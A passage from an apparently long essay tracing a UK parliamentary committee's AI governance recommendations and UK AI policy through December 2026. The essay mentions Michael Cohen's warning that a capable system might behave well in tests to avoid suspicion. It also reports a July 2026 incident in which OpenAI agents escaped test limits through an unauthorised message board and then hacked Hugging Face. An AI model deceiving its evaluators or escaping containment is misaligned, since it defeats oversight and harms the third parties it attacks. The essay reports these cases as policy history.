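| 3. Misrepresentation | Both the culprits and those who let it happen are responsible | A law against sexually explicit deepfakes; action against platforms that are slow to remove election fakes |
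| 4. Data | Competition depends on wide access | Action against abuse of market power; a National Data Bank of anonymised public data |
| 5. Compute | Researchers and start-ups need access | Published terms for using public supercomputers; a study of a National Compute Cluster |
| 6. Black box | Some models will remain unexplainable | Regulators to give priority to testing outputs |
| 7. Open source | A competitive market matters more than "open" or "closed" | Public bodies to choose whichever model suits the task |
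| 8. Copyright | Developers should license the works they use | Payment for past infringements, a licensing system and probably a new authority |
| 9. Liability | Courts should not have to settle it alone | Guidance on existing law, and new statutes where appropriate |
| 10. Employment | Education is the main remedy | A review of AI's effects on jobs and skills; retraining for workers at risk |
| 11. International coordination | Countries should cooperate without a global regime | Summits to discuss risks and share good practice |
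| 12. Existential risk | It is not an immediate concern, but governments should not ignore it | National security bodies to lead, with the AI Safety Institute's support |

Some of these answers, such as compulsory licensing or a new rule on liability, would almost certainly need an Act of Parliament. The committee therefore asked for more law here than in its chapter on legislation, where it wanted the government only to be ready to legislate.

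### Testing what nobody can explain

The committee thought the black box was perhaps the most far-reaching challenge, because public policy and science usually depend on checking the reasons for a conclusion. That may be impossible with neural networks, however good their predictions are. The committee told regulators to put testing first, while still trying to find out how models reached their results.

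This is in tension with another of its recommendations. The MPs wanted trained people to review every AI decision that could affect someone's rights, for example in insurance or recruitment, and wanted those affected to be able to challenge it. But they also warned that a human reviewer may not be able to scrutinise a complex model effectively. A reviewer who cannot find out why a model rejected an applicant may have little evidence beyond the applicant's file.

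The MPs had expert support for their pessimism. The scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, which the committee quoted, found in May 2024 that researchers could not yet explain in terms people can understand how general-purpose models reach their outputs. The committee went further and expected some models to remain unexplainable.

The committee was therefore right not to make approval depend on a full explanation, but a partial one can still be useful, and could be most useful where testing outputs is weakest. Michael Cohen had warned that a very capable system might behave well in tests to avoid suspicion. Its outputs would then look fine, and only its internal activity might reveal the deception.

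### Open models and copyright

On open source, the committee declined to choose between open and closed models. It wanted a market with room for both, and took investment in both as evidence that such a market existed. But in its answer on data, it worried that a small group of developers might dominate the most advanced AI. Investors put money where they expect profits, and they may expect profits because there are few competitors.

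Treating openness as a question of competition also leaves out the main objection to it. Clifford had told the committee that opponents saw the release of a dangerous model as "irreversible proliferation". The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, reported that people were making such images mostly with open-source tools. It wanted more oversight of open models before release. The committee asked how the government would give police and regulators enough resources to respond, which would help only after the models were released. Donelan dealt with the safety question more directly, taking the position that openness should worry people more as a model's capabilities become more dangerous.

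The committee was much firmer on copyright. The government had confirmed in February that the voluntary code between AI companies and the creative industries had failed. The MPs argued that, in the meantime, developers could go on using copyrighted material without paying. They thought it "inevitable" that any solution would include a financial settlement for past infringements and a licensing system for future use, and they wanted the government to impose a solution if the two sides could not agree. The phrase "past infringements" went further than the law then did, because courts were still considering whether training on copyrighted works was an infringement, notably in the New York Times's case against OpenAI and Microsoft.

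### Who pays for a biased model

The government's February paper uses an invented case to show why liability is difficult to assign. An accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys a recruitment tool from a British company, which built it on a foreign developer's general model. The developer had trained the model on biased employment records. The tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, Ms Smith, who brings a discrimination claim. Under equality law, the accountancy firm would usually be responsible, although it had the least influence over the model.

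The committee wanted anyone who uses AI to inflict harm to face the consequences, whether they are a developer, an intermediary or a user. It asked for guidance on who is liable under existing law, and for governments to settle the question by statute "where appropriate" instead of waiting for the courts. A statute could help Count Your Pennies, since court cases are slow and a judge can decide only the dispute at hand. But the MPs did not address the hard question of how a statute should divide liability among the three companies.

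### No global regime

In 2023 the committee thought countries needed to develop the rules for AI together. By 2024 it was "unconvinced" that a global regime was realistic or desirable. It saw differences between countries' rules as inevitable, and sometimes as healthy economic competition. It had also seen geopolitical rivalry grow. For example, G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had said it would stop using Chinese hardware suppliers to protect its ties with American partners, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it.

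These are good reasons to doubt that countries will agree on everything, but they do not rule out a treaty on one narrow danger. The committee cited Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who wanted a treaty requiring developers to build an off-switch into their software. The committee did not say whether that would be acceptable.

The MPs now endorsed the White Paper's view that an existential threat from AI was improbable. Their evidence was less definite, since the scientific report of May 2024 had found that experts disagreed about how likely the worst outcomes were. The committee wanted regulators to concentrate on present harms and left existential risk mainly to the national security services. Those services are a natural choice for dealing with terrorism or biological weapons, but less so for a company losing control of its own model. If the danger grew, the committee wanted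 countries to discuss their response at events such as the AI Safety Summits, which would mean starting negotiations when they had the least time for them.

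## What UK policy took up, July 2024 to December 2026

Labour won the July 2024 general election on a firmer promise than any in the committee's final report. In its manifesto, which Jones (2026) quotes in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, the party pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Many in the industry expected an AI Bill in the new government's first King's Speech that month, according to The Independent's *Labour announces host of new tech rules*. The government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

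### The reply of January 2025

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the new government's reply on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after its own report. Ministers agreed with the committee that AI needed its own law. They said they would "shortly" consult on binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

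Ministers credited the committee for their policy of legislating on AI, but Labour had promised an AI law outright before it took office. The committee had told the next government only to be ready to legislate if other measures failed.

They also promised to put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing. An Act of Parliament would define the institute's job, and ministers could not easily close it or change its purpose. This would not necessarily give it power over companies. The stated aim, which Whittaker of the law firm Burges Salmon quotes in *Governance of AI*, was to strengthen its role "leading voluntary collaboration with AI developers", so a company could presumably still have refused to hand over a model.

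Ministers were fairly plain in refusing the committee's request for details of the institute's access to unreleased models, replying that many of the details were commercially sensitive. That is a good reason to withhold some test results but a weaker one for withholding the name of a company that refused access, since naming it would embarrass the company without revealing how its model works.

On most of the twelve challenges, ministers listed work already under way, much as their predecessors had done in 2023.

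### The Bill that did not arrive

The government had planned to hold its consultation in spring 2025, as Whittaker noted from another policy paper published that January, but it did not do so. By June, ministers were planning a wider Bill that would also cover copyright, and the Bill was delayed by at least a year.

In February 2025, before any change in the law, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on serious risks such as crime and threats to national security, not on bias. This left bias, the first of the committee's twelve challenges, to the existing regulators.

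The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, contained no AI Bill either. The committee had warned in 2023 that if the government missed its chance to legislate, a law was unlikely before late 2025, but the delay lasted even longer. Jones found digital policy spread across many Bills instead, on subjects including cyber security, police reform and facial recognition. One of the measures that did concern AI was meant to loosen rules by letting businesses test AI products in controlled conditions where existing regulation was slowing innovation, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers*.

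### What became of the recommendations

Some of the committee's narrower requests did better than the Bill.

| What the committee wanted in 2024 | Result by December 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the regulatory gap analysis | Sidestepped in the reply | Ministers pointed to a new Regulatory Innovation Office, which helps regulators update their rules and work together |
| More money for regulators | Partly done | Ministers promised to fund regulators' AI skills |
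| Criteria for legislating, with quarterly reports | Not done | MPs were still asking for risk thresholds in November 2026 |
| Transparency standard for all public bodies | Partly done | Compulsory for central departments and about 85 other bodies |
| Deepfake offence | Done | The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create sexually explicit deepfakes of adults without consent |
| Copyright licensing system | Not done | Ministers dropped their preferred alternative but did not choose another |
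| Public compute and data | Partly done | A national AI supercomputer opened in Bristol in 2025; ministers promised a National Data Library |
| Clearer liability | Not done | Two parliamentary committees still found the law inadequate in 2026 |
| Rules on privacy, including police facial recognition | In progress | The Home Office began consulting on a legal framework in December 2025 |
| Review of AI's effect on jobs | At least partly done | The government published an assessment in January 2026 |
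| Details of the institute's access to models | Refused | Ministers cited commercial sensitivity |

Many of these results are hard to trace to the committee. The strongest evidence of its influence is the transparency standard, a form for reporting how public bodies use algorithms. The Conservative government had made the form compulsory for departments after Greg Clark complained, and the committee then asked for it to cover every public body. Whittaker reports that Labour was extending the requirement to a priority group of agencies at arm's length from ministers, but only recommended the standard to the rest of the public sector. The requirement therefore does not cover police forces, whose cameras were the committee's main example of a threat to privacy.

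Other pressures explain more of this policy than the committee's recommendations do. The deepfake ban was in Labour's manifesto, and the Conservative peer Baroness Owen had campaigned for it in the House of Lords. Sunak's government had promised the Bristol supercomputer in 2023, before the committee wrote its recommendations. Bias in the Police National Database's facial recognition software had strengthened the case for rules on the technology.

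The committee had wanted AI developers to obtain licences for copyrighted works, but in December 2024 the government proposed to let them train on such works unless the owners opted out. The creative industries objected strongly, and in March 2026 ministers said that the opt-out was no longer their preferred option. Seven months later Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, was still asking what they would do instead. Her House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026) also asked when they would start a consultation, due that summer, on digital replicas, which are AI copies of a performer's voice or appearance. Meanwhile, a market in collective licences was emerging without the new authority that the science committee had thought would probably be needed.

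The quarterly reports depended on risk thresholds that had not been defined, so ministers had little to report against. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which by then was examining AI policy in the Commons, listed the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds first among the gaps in British AI safety. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), cites the January assessment of AI and the labour market, so that part of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's advice on employment did result in a document.

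Of the twelve challenges, liability saw the least change in policy. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large developers had too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). In the government's hypothetical recruitment case, the accountancy firm would probably still bear the liability.

### The committee loses its department

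Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which left the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee with no department to examine. The department's work went to the Cabinet Office, an expanded business department and the culture department, according to the committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026).

In September, the Commons changed its rules and the committee became the Science and Technology Committee again. Its formal remit covered only the Government Office for Science, which supports the chief scientific adviser (Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit*, 2026). Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who had succeeded Clark, remained chair. The former Business and Trade Committee, chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne, took on scrutiny of the expanded business department.

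Onwurah's committee can still study AI under its smaller remit. Its predecessor had the same remit in October 2022, when it launched the inquiry that produced the twelve challenges. But Onwurah's committee no longer scrutinises the ministers who decide AI policy, so it has less chance to hold them to the committee's earlier recommendations.

Onwurah had warned in August that the departments inheriting the work might lack the capacity to give it proper attention, as Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026) reported. Her warning gained some support in the autumn, when Dinenage had to ask which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright, and Onwurah needed answers from two ministers to a single letter.

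Burnham did raise AI's standing in other ways. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now attended Cabinet. Lord Vallance, who had warned against rushing to regulate when he was chief scientific adviser, chaired a new AI taskforce that reported to the prime minister. At the end of November, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

### The calls of 2026

Onwurah's letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), was about an incident in July. Several OpenAI agents, AI systems that act with little supervision, had escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Onwurah asked Narayan whether companies had to report such incidents, and whether their voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The final report of 2024 had made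 the second question a test of whether to legislate.

She also objected to Matt Clifford taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research. Clifford, who had represented Sunak at Bletchley Park, soon resigned from ARIA. McDonald (2026), a science minister, replied about Clifford on 18 September and left the safety questions to Narayan. Five days later, Narayan (2026) told Byrne, who had separately asked about regulation, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

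The human rights committee published its report on 14 September, after an inquiry of over a year. The committee wanted an AI Bill that would ban some uses of AI, require prior approval for others that put human rights at high risk, and place duties on everyone in the supply chain. One independent regulator would set codes of practice and punish companies that broke the rules, according to the committee's press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

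This is much closer to the EU's AI Act than to anything the science committee proposed. The science committee was content to start with existing regulators, but the human rights committee reported that those regulators could not test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones. The human rights committee also thought that putting a human in the loop was not enough to ensure meaningful human involvement in an automated decision.

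Byrne's committee looked more at the most capable models. It questioned former and current employees of the leading developers on 13 October, and published its report on 18 November. The MPs found ten gaps:

1. The government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. No law gives the state access to models.
3. Nobody independent has to verify companies' safety claims.
4. Controls are too weak on training, on containment and on models that companies use internally before release.
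5. Developers need not produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They need not report serious incidents.
7. The government lacks powers to restrict or halt a model's use.
8. Safeguards are insufficient for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.
9. People harmed by AI lack adequate ways to hold someone liable and get redress.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

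The committee wanted targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for individuals, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It did not think one law would close all the gaps. The government would have to explain how old and new laws fitted together.

These demands go well beyond those of 2023. The due regard duty would not have addressed any of the first eight gaps. Byrne's committee also had an answer to Stephen Metcalfe's complaint that nobody could tell him what a Bill should contain. Byrne's committee treated irreversible release as a safety problem, whereas the science committee had discussed open models mainly as a competition issue.

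The two 2026 reports provide part of the gap analysis that ministers had not promised to publish, but they leave open the choice between a single regulator for all AI and a regime for frontier models. A single regulator would have to understand recruitment, policing and medicine. A frontier regime could be small, but it would do little for someone rejected by ordinary hiring software.

### Access to models and the case against a law

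Ministers accepted much of the committee's diagnosis. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan said the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks. He announced plans for responding to incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. He was also considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, so that organisations would identify and report near misses.

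Senior officials admitted at the October hearing that the government had not decided how or when to act, according to Byrne in the press notice *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Yet the same month the government proposed a new clause for the cyber Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The clause could partly close the second gap without an AI Bill.

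By the end of November the government's emphasis had shifted to international agreement, which it wanted before introducing a dedicated law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham told the Liaison Committee on 30 November that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, a possibility the science committee had dismissed in 2023. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Countries would agree that people must be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers should report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage risks, and AI should be kept from bad actors.

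Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argued against a British AI law on 6 December. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it legislated, and that testing before release should not become a legal duty. He said no single country could pass such a law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*), and that it was not as easy as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

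The worry about access is reasonable. By then the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other new models, so it had access that it could lose. Narayan had said in October that ministers had been working with the companies and the US government to "retain" access before release, which suggests they did not assume it would continue. But the argument also gives the companies a good deal of influence over British law, because the fear that they might withdraw from voluntary testing had become a reason not to make it compulsory.

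Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Parliament has that legal power, but a company could respond by not selling there, and a rule about sales would not cover a model that its developer uses only in its own laboratories in California. Reynolds's argument is strongest for models like that and weaker for incident reporting, which need not delay a release and which Burnham wanted other countries to accept anyway.

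Byrne had also asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic declined, saying the redacted material could help other developers if it became public. On 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), Byrne asked for a confidential copy instead and gave the company a week to provide it.
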